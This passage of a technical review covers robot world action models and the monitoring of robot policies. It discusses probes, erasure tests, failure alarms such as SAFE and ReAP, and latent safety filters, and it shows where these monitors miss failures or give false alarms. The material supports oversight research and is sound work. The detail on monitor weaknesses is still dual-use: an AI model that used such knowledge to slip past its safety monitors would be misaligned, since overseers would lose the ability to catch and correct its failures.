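| 29 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The directions that matter for the action carry less information about the future than random ones do. The comparison puts the action directions at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers weighted the random draw towards directions along which the activations vary most, which tend to carry more information about everything. A score of 0.41 is also far from zero.

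### Erasing the future

To test whether the action network uses this information, Wang and colleagues erased it:

1. They took the future change $\Delta z$ and subtracted whatever a linear regression could predict from the correct action $a$ and the robot's own state $s$, leaving $r = \Delta z - W[a; s]$.
2. In each layer, they fitted a probe for $r$, removed the directions it used and fitted another. They collected 128 to 192 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions in a matrix $U$.
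3. They replaced the activations along those directions with their average $\mu$, so that $\tilde x = x - UU^\top(x-\mu)$.
4. They passed the edited activations to the action network in four neighbouring layers at a time and left the video network's own computation alone.
5. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions, again drawn to match how the activations vary.

Suppose an activation is (7, 2), the average is (3, 1), and the first number encodes $r$. Erasing the future replaces the first number with its average, which gives (3, 2). A control that happened to erase the second number would give (7, 1).

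Fast-WAM starts each action from random noise, so its actions vary even when nothing else changes. The researchers therefore scored erasure as the shift it causes divided by the shift caused by drawing new noise. If erasure moves the planned path by 2 mm and new noise moves it by 5 mm, the score is 0.4.

| Layers edited | Shift, future erased | Shift, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
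| 14–17 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 18–21 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 22–25 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 26–29 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

Erasing the future shifted the action less than new noise did, except in the last four layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the information remains largely unused. The model may still use some of it, since erasing the future had a larger effect than the control in every row, and about three quarters larger in layers 18 to 21. The action network also receives activations from all 30 layers, so editing four of them may leave copies of the information in the others.

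The subtraction in the first step narrows the conclusion further. Suppose a cup's future position depends on how far the robot pushes it and how far it then slides. Subtracting what the push explains leaves only the slide, so the test can show whether the robot allows for the slide, but not whether it uses the position it expects the cup to reach. The researchers had good reason to subtract, since they might otherwise have erased information about the action itself. But the parts of the future most useful for choosing an action are often closely tied to that action.

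Wang and colleagues repeated the gradient analyses on JEPA-WAM and CSWAM, two other WAMs that predict the future only during training, and found the same pattern. They report erasure results only for Fast-WAM and their own redesign, so there is no causal evidence for JEPA-WAM or CSWAM.

### Giving the action access to the forecast

The redesign, RelayWAM, adds small layers between the two networks from layer 14 onwards. For each planned movement, these layers gather information from the video network's activations based on the instruction, the robot's state and the current draft of the action, then pass it to the action network as an extra input. They make up less than 0.6 per cent of the parameters, and RelayWAM still generates no future video. In RelayWAM, erasing information about the future in layers 12 to 20 shifted the action markedly.

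The team trained four versions of the model, with or without the new layers and with or without future prediction. LIBERO-Plus repeats the LIBERO tasks with changes to the camera, lighting, layout and other conditions.

| Success rate (%) | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81.9 | 46.3 |
| Future prediction only (Fast-WAM) | 97.6 | 51.5 |
| New layers only | 96.3 | 56.4 |
| Both (RelayWAM) | 98.2 | 72.0 |

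RelayWAM scored 72.03 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 51.50 per cent for Fast-WAM. Future prediction added 15.6 points with the new layers but only 5.2 without them, as expected if the layers let the action network use what video training provides. The layers also added 10.1 points without any future prediction, so part of RelayWAM's lead does not come from prediction.

On ordinary LIBERO, future prediction helped Fast-WAM a lot, but its action network made little use of the erased information. As Yuan and colleagues proposed, video training can evidently improve a policy without giving it much foresight.

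On a real arm picking artificial apples under coloured light, RelayWAM succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts and Fast-WAM in 3.

### Where generating a future helps

Other WAMs generate the future while the robot works. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that produces video and actions together. After each group of movements, the program replaces the generated frames in the model's memory with real camera images so that errors in the video don't accumulate. On ten tasks absent from its training data, DreamZero completed 39.5 per cent of the steps on average, compared with 16.3 per cent for the best VLA.

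Ye and colleagues observed that most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video and that the robot carried out whatever the video showed. This suggests that the actions follow the video, but an error in processing the scene could instead have made both wrong. DreamZero's lead over VLAs is also inconclusive, since the models start from different pretrained networks.

In a better-controlled comparison, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, 2026) trained two versions of one model that differed only in whether the action network had access to the future frames.

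| Success rate (%) | With future | Without future |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| LIBERO, 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| New tasks | 6.25 | 2.10 |
| New tasks, after watching videos of them | 69.90 | 5.90 |

The first row agrees with Yuan and colleagues' result, and the others show what their tests missed. The last row is the strongest evidence that a WAM's actions can depend on its forecast. The videos of the new tasks included no actions, so the researchers used them to train only the video network. Both versions received this training, but it led to successful movements only in the version with access to the future frames.

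The gap can be even larger on varied real-world data. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on DROID, a collection of robot recordings from 564 scenes, and tested them in unfamiliar surroundings. Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2 per cent of simulated trials and 13.3 per cent of real ones, while a policy that generated the predicted future first succeeded in 96.7 per cent of simulated trials and 80.0 per cent of real ones.

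### A forecast computed from noise

A policy may need very little of the generated video. Zhou and colleagues took the version with access to the future and stopped the video network after the first of its ten denoising passes, when its input for the future frames is still pure noise. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the policy with this single pass scored 8 to 90 points higher than the version without access to the future, depending on the test. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points.

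The training objective helps explain how noise can be useful. The video network learns to output $\epsilon - y$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $y$ the true future. Pure noise carries no information about $y$, so the best possible output is

$$\epsilon - \mathbb E[y \mid \text{current image, instruction}]$$

To produce its output, the network has to compute the average of all the futures that could follow, so its activations can contain a blurred forecast before any picture exists. Replacing the noise with zeros lowered the average score from 94.2 per cent to 54.9, and replacing it with learned vectors lowered it to 52.7, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having more tokens to compute with.

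An average is less useful when the possible futures differ. If the robot could move a cup around either side of an obstacle, the average shows a faint cup on both sides. Kapoor and colleagues found that a policy trained on features from a single noisy pass fitted the DROID demonstrations poorly. Their model, iWAM, learns to compress the denoising process into one pass. During training, it also matches each demonstrated action with the particular noise from which the video network would generate the demonstrated future. iWAM succeeded in 93.3 per cent of the simulated trials, and a variant succeeded in 85.0 per cent of the real ones.

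Zhou and colleagues conclude that a policy must model the future at run time to generalise well. RelayWAM is a possible counterexample, because it scored 72.0 per cent on LIBERO-Plus without any future frames. However, LIBERO-Plus scores may not be comparable between the two papers, because the version of Fast-WAM that generates video and action together scored 67.7 per cent in one and 59.1 per cent in the other.

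Zhou and colleagues' efficient model, Simple-WAM, uses one noisy pass and scored 79.5 per cent. Like iWAM, it produces no finished video for an observer to watch, even though its actions depend on a forecast.

### Copying a demonstrator or comparing actions

A policy that uses its forecast may still not be weighing the consequences of different actions. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that a WAM trained only on demonstrations has the same ideal policy as a model that copies the actions directly. If $h$ is what the robot has observed, $y$ the future and $a$ the action, then

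$$\sum_y p(y \mid h)\,p(a \mid h, y) = p(a \mid h)$$

Suppose demonstrators push a cup gently 60 per cent of the time and firmly 40 per cent. The cup reaches the tray after half of the gentle pushes and all of the firm ones. The WAM generates a successful future with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. In the demonstrations, a successful push was gentle with probability 0.3/0.7, and a failed push was always gentle. The WAM therefore pushes gently with probability 0.7 × (0.3/0.7) + 0.3 = 0.6, exactly as often as the demonstrators. A planner with an action-conditioned world model would compare success rates of 50 and 100 per cent and always push firmly.

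Bayes' rule can recover each push's success rate from the WAM's probabilities, but sampling a future and then a matching action doesn't compare those rates. The calculation fails for actions the demonstrators never took, and it can mislead if the demonstrators relied on something the robot can't observe. Yu gives an example in which the demonstrator always chooses an action worth 1/2, while the alternative is worth either 1 or 0. More demonstrations wouldn't show which value is correct, but the robot could find out by trying the alternative once.

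The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it's compatible with the large differences that Zhou's and Kapoor's teams measured. With limited data, predicting video can make the same ideal policy much easier to learn. The equality also no longer holds if a program selects among the imagined futures. Acting only on imagined successes would raise the share of firm pushes in the example to 57 per cent.

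### Does the video match the movement?

Several studies compare a WAM's predicted video with the result of executing its actions. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.19 decibels between the video predicted by a version of Nvidia's model of the same name and a simulator's video of the same actions, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 7 per cent of the brightness range. The paper calls this strong consistency, but the measure is insensitive to small objects. A video whose only error was a missing object covering 1 per cent of the image, with those pixels wrong by half the brightness range, would score 26 decibels, better than the reported figure.

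A model's generated video can show a different outcome from the one its actions produce. *EVO-WAM* (2026) gives an example in which the video shows a robot placing a stapler on a scale. When the researchers executed the accompanying actions in a simulator, the gripper moved towards the scale but left the stapler on the table.

*Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) describes WISE, a program that compares the proposed action with the movement shown in the imagined video before the robot moves. A separate inverse dynamics model infers that movement from the video. WISE also scores how smooth the action is and how much progress the video shows, then picks the best of four candidates. With a small version of Cosmos 3, this raised success from 3 to 12 of 50 episodes. Selecting on the match alone gave 8, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. With DreamZero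 on LIBERO, the full method raised success from 75.1 to 78.3 per cent over 2,000 episodes. The comparison can detect that the arm won't move as imagined, but not whether the stapler will stay in the gripper.

World models that take actions as input need similar checks, because a planner that compares actions relies on their forecasts. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares the arm's path in the generated video with a simulator's replay of the same actions. It also cites MiraBench, a benchmark in which videos could look plausible without reflecting changes that should have made the robot fail.

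Even a close match doesn't show that the action depends on the video. To test whether it does, a researcher could keep the camera image and instruction fixed, replace a generated video of the cup moving left with one of it moving right, and see which way the arm pushes.

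## Can these readings support oversight of robots and agents?

WISE already provides a simple form of oversight by comparing an imagined video with a proposed movement. An overseer needs to find out what a robot is aiming at, predict what its actions will cause, notice when it is likely to fail, and correct it. These tasks require different evidence. To read a robot's aim from its activations, we need a representation that controls what the robot does. To warn of failure, we only need a signal that reliably accompanies failure where the robot works, even if the policy doesn't use that signal.

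### What the robot is aiming at

A probe that decodes the robot's target would help an overseer most directly. But Jiang and colleagues could decode the requested object almost perfectly from policies that then reached for a different one. A display built on their probe would have shown "milk" in simulated runs where π0.5 mostly went for the ketchup. The display would look reliable in ordinary runs, where the instruction and the scene indicate the same object. It would be wrong when the robot reaches for an object it wasn't asked for, which is when an operator most needs the display.

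A better probe would predict which object the arm will approach, much as the Sokoban probes predicted later moves. Its test set would need runs in which the instruction and the scene conflict. Alarms can't replace such a probe, because a robot that confidently fetches the wrong object may show no sign of trouble.

Some readings are useful even if the policy doesn't use the information. Jiang and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who decoded symbolic states of objects and actions from OpenVLA for monitoring within a cognitive architecture, a larger program that coordinates a robot's functions. If a probe correctly shows that a drawer is open, the overseer learns something about the room. A separate camera system could show the same thing, so the case for reading it from the policy depends on cost and accuracy.

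### Pictures of imagined futures

Assran and colleagues used V-JEPA 2-AC to control robot arms in two laboratories without collecting training data from those robots. The model's planner compares predicted futures, which a person can view only through a separately trained frame decoder.

A decoder can draw a convincing picture of an inaccurate latent state. It normally learns from encodings of real images, and everything it draws resembles those images. Suppose a latent state stores a cup's position twice, as $u_1$ and $u_2$, which agree in every real image. The decoder can then learn to draw the cup at $u_1$ and ignore $u_2$. If the world model predicts $(10, 30)$, the picture shows a cup at 10 cm and no sign that the two numbers disagree, but the planner's distance to the goal depends on both.

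The decoder also has to fill in whatever the latent state omits. If the state doesn't record whether the cup is full, the picture may show the most common case. Finally, the world model may predict $(30, 30)$ when the cup will stop at 10 cm. Even a decoder that works perfectly will then draw a sharp picture of something that won't happen.

Encoding the picture again would expose the first error, because the result would be $(10, 10)$ instead of $(10, 30)$. It would not expose the last error, which the engineer can find only by executing the actions and comparing the forecast with the outcome, as in the tests of latent rollouts. Those tests found large errors in models that controlled their tasks well, so a clear picture shouldn't count as evidence of an accurate forecast.

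### An alarm trained on a policy's activations

Failure alarms are the most developed use of internal readings. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained small networks to predict failure from the last-layer activations of VLAs. They labelled each run only as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. One version scores the activation vector $e_\tau$ at each step and adds up the scores:

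$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

where $g$ is a two-layer network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. The other version uses an LSTM. Either one raises an alarm when $s_t$ crosses a threshold that varies over the run.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which turns scores into decisions with a known error rate. The researchers record the scores of successful runs and set the threshold high enough that at most a chosen share $\alpha$ of new successful runs should ever exceed it. This guarantee requires the new runs to resemble the recorded ones.

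Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on a real Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST. They collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks out of training. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Signal | Familiar tasks (%) | New tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
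| SAFE, two-layer network | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Distance to stored activations | 80.4 | 60.3 |
| Uncertainty about the action | 59.2 | 53.5 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 45.2 | 38.0 |

The activations clearly carry more information about failure than the two action-based signals, but much of the advantage disappears on new tasks. On those tasks, disagreement between plans does worse than guessing, perhaps because a frozen robot keeps making the same plan. In simulation, SAFE did better on new tasks, averaging 78.0 per cent.

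An alarm can also score well just by tracking how long a run has lasted. LIBERO stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest, and an alarm that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this in their main comparison by scoring every run of a task at the step where the task's shortest run ended. On the real robot, all runs of a task had the same length.

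SAFE sometimes raised an alarm before a person reviewing the video thought intervention was necessary. With π0-FAST in LIBERO, it flagged 40 per cent of the failures after the first time step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the detector was probably responding to a difficult task or starting layout. Such a warning is useful, but it isn't evidence that SAFE detected a mistake as it developed. In the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

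### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's usefulness depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and the detector catches 90 per cent of the failures and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of the successful runs.

| | Failed runs | Successful runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Of the 140 alarms, 45 are correct, or 32 per cent. If half of the runs failed, as in Gu and colleagues' real-robot data, the same detector would give 450 true and 50 false alarms, so 90 per cent would be correct. With only 50 failed runs, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.5 per cent for 90 per cent of the alarms to be correct.

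The detector in this example is also much better than SAFE was on the real robot. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, SAFE's 86.8 per cent corresponds to catching about 62 per cent of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. At the same false-alarm rate, its 64.2 per cent on new tasks corresponds to catching about 22 per cent. With that 22 per cent detection rate, the 1,000 runs would produce 11 true alarms and 95 false ones.

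Whether this is acceptable depends on how disruptive each alarm is. Pausing for a second 95 times may be fine if it prevents 45 breakages, but a person who is called in 140 times may start to ignore the alarm.

### When conditions change

The false alarm rate can also exceed its promised limit. Gu and colleagues set their thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones. In three of the five combinations of policy and test environment, the share of successful runs that triggered the alarm was higher than the chosen $\alpha$.

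Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to make SAFE more robust by widening its training and calibration data. They ran the policy again with distracting objects added to scenes and with reworded instructions. They then tested both detectors on a real robot with stronger changes, including new objects and tasks, clutter and different lighting. The F1 scores in the table are averaged over nine settings of $\alpha$ and combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

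| Alarm | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm in every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The extra data helped with both policies, but for π0, an alarm that always sounds has a higher F1 score than both detectors. If a share $p$ of runs fail, that alarm scores $2p/(1+p)$, so its score of 0.73 means that about 58 per cent of the test runs failed. If 5 per cent had failed, it would have scored only 0.10. F1 scores from a test in which most runs fail are therefore weak evidence of how well an alarm would work on a robot that usually succeeds.

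SAFECAST's reported areas under the ROC curve aren't comparable with SAFE's either. SAFECAST's areas cover only the part of the curve that the chosen thresholds reach, and the constant alarm gets 0 instead of the 0.5 that the usual calculation would give.

### Watching the camera and the actions instead

The monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses only the robot's camera images and the policy's proposed actions, so it doesn't need to read the policy's internals. A pretrained image encoder and a small network with a scoring layer estimate how likely the current scene is to belong to a failed run. A second network, in effect a small world model built for detecting failures, predicts how the first network's representation of the scene will change if the robot carries out the proposed actions. The same scoring layer then rates the predicted scene, and the monitor raises an alarm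 if either score crosses its threshold.

Their main measure rewards early warnings and penalises false alarms:

$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{caught}}\Big(1-\frac{t_i}{T_i}\Big) + \frac{N_{\text{quiet}}}{N_{\text{succ}}}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of the first alarm in failed run $i$, $T_i$ is the length of that run, and $N_{\text{quiet}}$ is the number of successful runs without an alarm. A monitor scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm or always raises one at the start. A monitor that catches every failure halfway through the run, with no false alarms, scores 0.75. The SAFE column shows the better of SAFE's two versions in simulation and the two-layer network on the real robot.

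| Policy and tasks | SAFE | ReAP, images only | ReAP, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.701 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.780 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.589 | 0.689 | 0.701 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.578 | 0.626 | 0.651 |
| π0.5, real, folding cloth | 0.624 | – | 0.603 |
| π0.5, real, stacking plates | 0.801 | – | 0.818 |
| π0.5, real, picking cubes | 0.572 | – | 0.718 |

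The complete monitor beats SAFE in six of the seven rows. For OpenVLA, even a detector trained on plain averaged features from the image encoder scored 0.635, slightly above SAFE. ReAP also warned earlier with OpenVLA, with its first alarm coming on average 33 per cent of the way through failed runs, compared with 64 per cent for SAFE. These averages count each missed failure as 100 per cent. However, the results don't separate familiar tasks from new ones, and Gu and colleagues designed SAFE for new tasks.

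Looking ahead contributed less than ReAP's design might suggest, as the network that rates the predicted scene beat the one that rates the current scene by only 0.005 to 0.014. The predicted-scene network uses the proposed actions, since replacing them with actions from another run of the same task lowered its score from 0.683 to 0.618. Liu and colleagues also retrained it with all actions set to zero, and it scored 0.520. This test probably exaggerates the value of the actions, because the images-only detector scored 0.671 without receiving any. Zeroing the actions must therefore have harmed the network in some other way.

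*Foresight* (2026) takes a related approach for long tasks. It trains a detector on the latent states of a world model that takes actions as input, again using only the final outcome of each run as a label.

### Activations against actions

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compared an internal signal and an action signal directly, without training on failures. The internal signal measures how unusual the last-layer activations $f$ are compared with those on the policy's fine-tuning data:

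$$s = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the activations normally vary little. The action signal relies on the overlap between successive plans. A policy may plan 50 movements, execute 20 and plan again, so the remaining 30 should roughly match the start of the new plan. The signal is the mismatch in the gripper's planned position, divided by its speed and smoothed over time.

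The table gives results for π0.5 on six real tasks, with about 80 runs each. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every failed run ranks above every successful one.

| Task | Activations | Actions | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
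| Mixer | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

On average, the action signal scores 0.83, the activations 0.72 and the combination 0.77, so adding the activations made this monitor worse. Seligmann and colleagues favour the combination because it is more consistent across tasks and policies. They also find that activations give earlier warnings than actions. On a measure of delay that also penalises imprecise alarms, activations do better for a second VLA, X-VLA, in simulation (0.20 against 0.27 for actions, where lower is better). For π0.5, actions do better, at 0.46 against 0.52 for activations.

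These results seem to contradict SAFE's, in which detectors using activations easily beat those using actions. This is probably partly because SAFE was trained on labelled failures, while the internal signal here measures only unfamiliarity, and a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar state. The action signal is also more refined than the one that did so badly in Gu and colleagues' test. The activations did help when a policy endlessly retried the same movement or fell back on a default one, because its plans then stayed consistent, which made the failure hard to detect from actions.

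Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, tested even simpler action signals in simulation. The share of steps at which an action changed sign predicted failure with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 to 0.93, while counting speed-limit violations gave only 0.41 to 0.69. Gupta calculated these signals over whole episodes, so the figures don't show how early a warning would come. Despite the title, the three policies tested were smaller robot policies, not large VLAs such as OpenVLA or π0.

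### Alarms based on a failed forecast

An alarm can also sound when the camera image differs from what a world model predicted. Seligmann and colleagues consider such alarms noisy when they use images, and say they need a lot of computation. In the studies of surprise in video models, prediction error rose with harmless changes of colour and didn't reliably rise with events that broke the laws of physics. A frozen arm is also easy to predict, so the error could fall just as the robot fails.

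A narrower forecast may work better. *ActFovea* (2026) uses the robot's geometry, joint readings and recent actions to check whether motion in the camera image matches the motion of the arm. When it finds a disturbance it can correct, it builds a repaired image and checks the resulting actions before using them. This raised success by 7.0 percentage points when the actions drifted and by 9.8 points when the images arrived late. When the camera feed froze, it brought the robot to a safe stop in every trial. A monitor that read only the policy's activations could easily miss a frozen feed, because each old image looks normal.

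### Overriding an unsafe action

Most of these alarms leave the correction to a person or another program. A safety filter makes the correction itself. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one inside a world model's latent space. People label images as showing a failure or not, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give negative values to latent states $z$ that show one. The filter then has to find states where no failure has happened yet but none of the robot's actions can prevent it. It learns a value $V$ that satisfies

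$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb E\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$.

Suppose a robot holds an open bag of sweets upright, with $\ell = 1$. If it tips the bag, the sweets start to slide. Nothing has spilled yet, so $\ell = 0.5$, but every action now leads to a spill with $V = -1$. The value of the tipped state is $\min(0.5, -1) = -1$. In the upright state, the robot can still lower the bag safely, which has a value of 1, so the upright state also has a value of 1. When the policy proposes tipping the bag, the filter predicts the next state, finds a value below its threshold and replaces tipping with the action that has the highest value.

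Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car with a known set of unsafe states. Using images, the filter flagged 98.6 per cent of the unsafe states and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the safe ones. A version trained on the true state flagged 95.0 per cent of the unsafe states and 1.0 per cent of the safe ones. In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the filter detected at step 14 that the blocks would fall, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had already fallen. The comparison filter in the table estimates the risk of a failure and intervenes when that risk exceeds a set limit.

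| Control in 50 runs | Lifted safely (%) | Toppled a block (%) | Did neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Comparison filter, looser limit | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| Comparison filter, stricter limit | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

With the latent filter, the number of runs with a toppled block fell from eighteen to ten, though chance could still explain the difference. Unlike the stricter comparison filter, it did not stop the robot from working.

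On a real robot arm, the task was to lift an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. A policy trained to lift the bag from the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter. The filter also stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upwards.

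This filter gets its readings from its own world model and never examines the policy, so it could protect against two policies and a person without retraining. The policy doesn't have to use the filter's forecast, which avoids a problem with target probes, but the forecast does have to be accurate.

### Hazards that the images don't show

The filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model without right turns, the filter treated states as hopeless if the car could escape only by turning right. When they changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth, the filter still prevented spills. But it failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and have different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to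 the Skittles bag, but that the world model had never learned how such bags move.

A hazard that leaves no visible trace is harder still. If a hot pan and a cold pan produce the same images, they produce the same latent state, and no filter that uses only that state can treat them differently. The labels also come from images, so a person couldn't label the hot pan as dangerous without other information. The POKEWORLD experiments suggest a partial remedy, since training a model to predict touch made stiffness easier to read even when the model received only images. That can help only if the images contain some clue to the hidden property, and otherwise the robot needs another sensor.

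A new kind of hazard normally requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) trains one filter on many possible hazards, so a user can specify what to avoid by supplying an image while the robot is in use.

### Internal monitoring or external safeguards?

The best evidence for internal monitoring is SAFE's result on familiar real-robot tasks, where activations were far more informative than the action-based signals. Reading the activations added less than a millisecond per step. Activations can also reveal trouble while the movements still look smooth. And a plan that a robot hasn't started to carry out, like those in the Sokoban agents, can't appear in its actions yet.

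So far, external monitors have worked better as alarms than monitors that read activations. ReAP did better than SAFE in most settings, and for π0.5, a simple check on successive plans did better than a check for unfamiliar activations. An external monitor can also keep working when the policy changes, as the Skittles filter did, whereas activations may mean something different in each network. Gu and colleagues had to train separate detectors for two versions of the same policy, each for a different type of robot, because their activations differed.

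Behavioural tests also currently work better than these readings for finding out a robot's aim. Jiang and colleagues asked for a different object, watched the arm, and found that the policies neglected instructions. They didn't need activations or special tools, although such a test can't cover every situation the robot will meet.

A physical limit on speed restricts how hard a robot can hit someone, whether or not anyone has predicted the collision. It can therefore be useful even if speed violations are only weakly linked to failure, which Gupta presents as a flaw in speed checks. In Gupta's tests, enforcing limits on position and speed didn't significantly reduce success. One policy's success rate fell from 62 to 56 per cent, but 50 runs per condition may be too few to show whether the limits caused that drop.

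On this evidence, an engineer should start with physical limits and a monitor that uses images and actions, then add the policy's activations if they help the monitor catch more failures at the same false-alarm rate. A fair test would add the activations to the inputs of ReAP's monitor and measure the improvement on new tasks. Even without an improvement, internal readings would still be worth pursuing as a way to learn the robot's aims and plans, which camera images reveal less about.

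As of late 2026, the evidence for these systems comes from simulations and laboratory robots. The papers on SAFE, ReAP, VLA-FAIL and the Skittles filter don't report that any deployed robot relies on such readings, or that any safety standard accepts them. In ReAP's real-robot tests, the program recorded its alarms but never changed what the arm did. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on their detector alone for safety around people, because it offers no formal guarantee. Gupta reports that some published robot software lacks even basic checks; OpenVLA's deployment script, for example, sends the network's outputs to the motors without checking their range. Gupta also cites Article 9 of the EU AI Act as requiring continuous monitoring of high-risk systems by 2027, but that monitoring could rely entirely on cameras and recorded actions.
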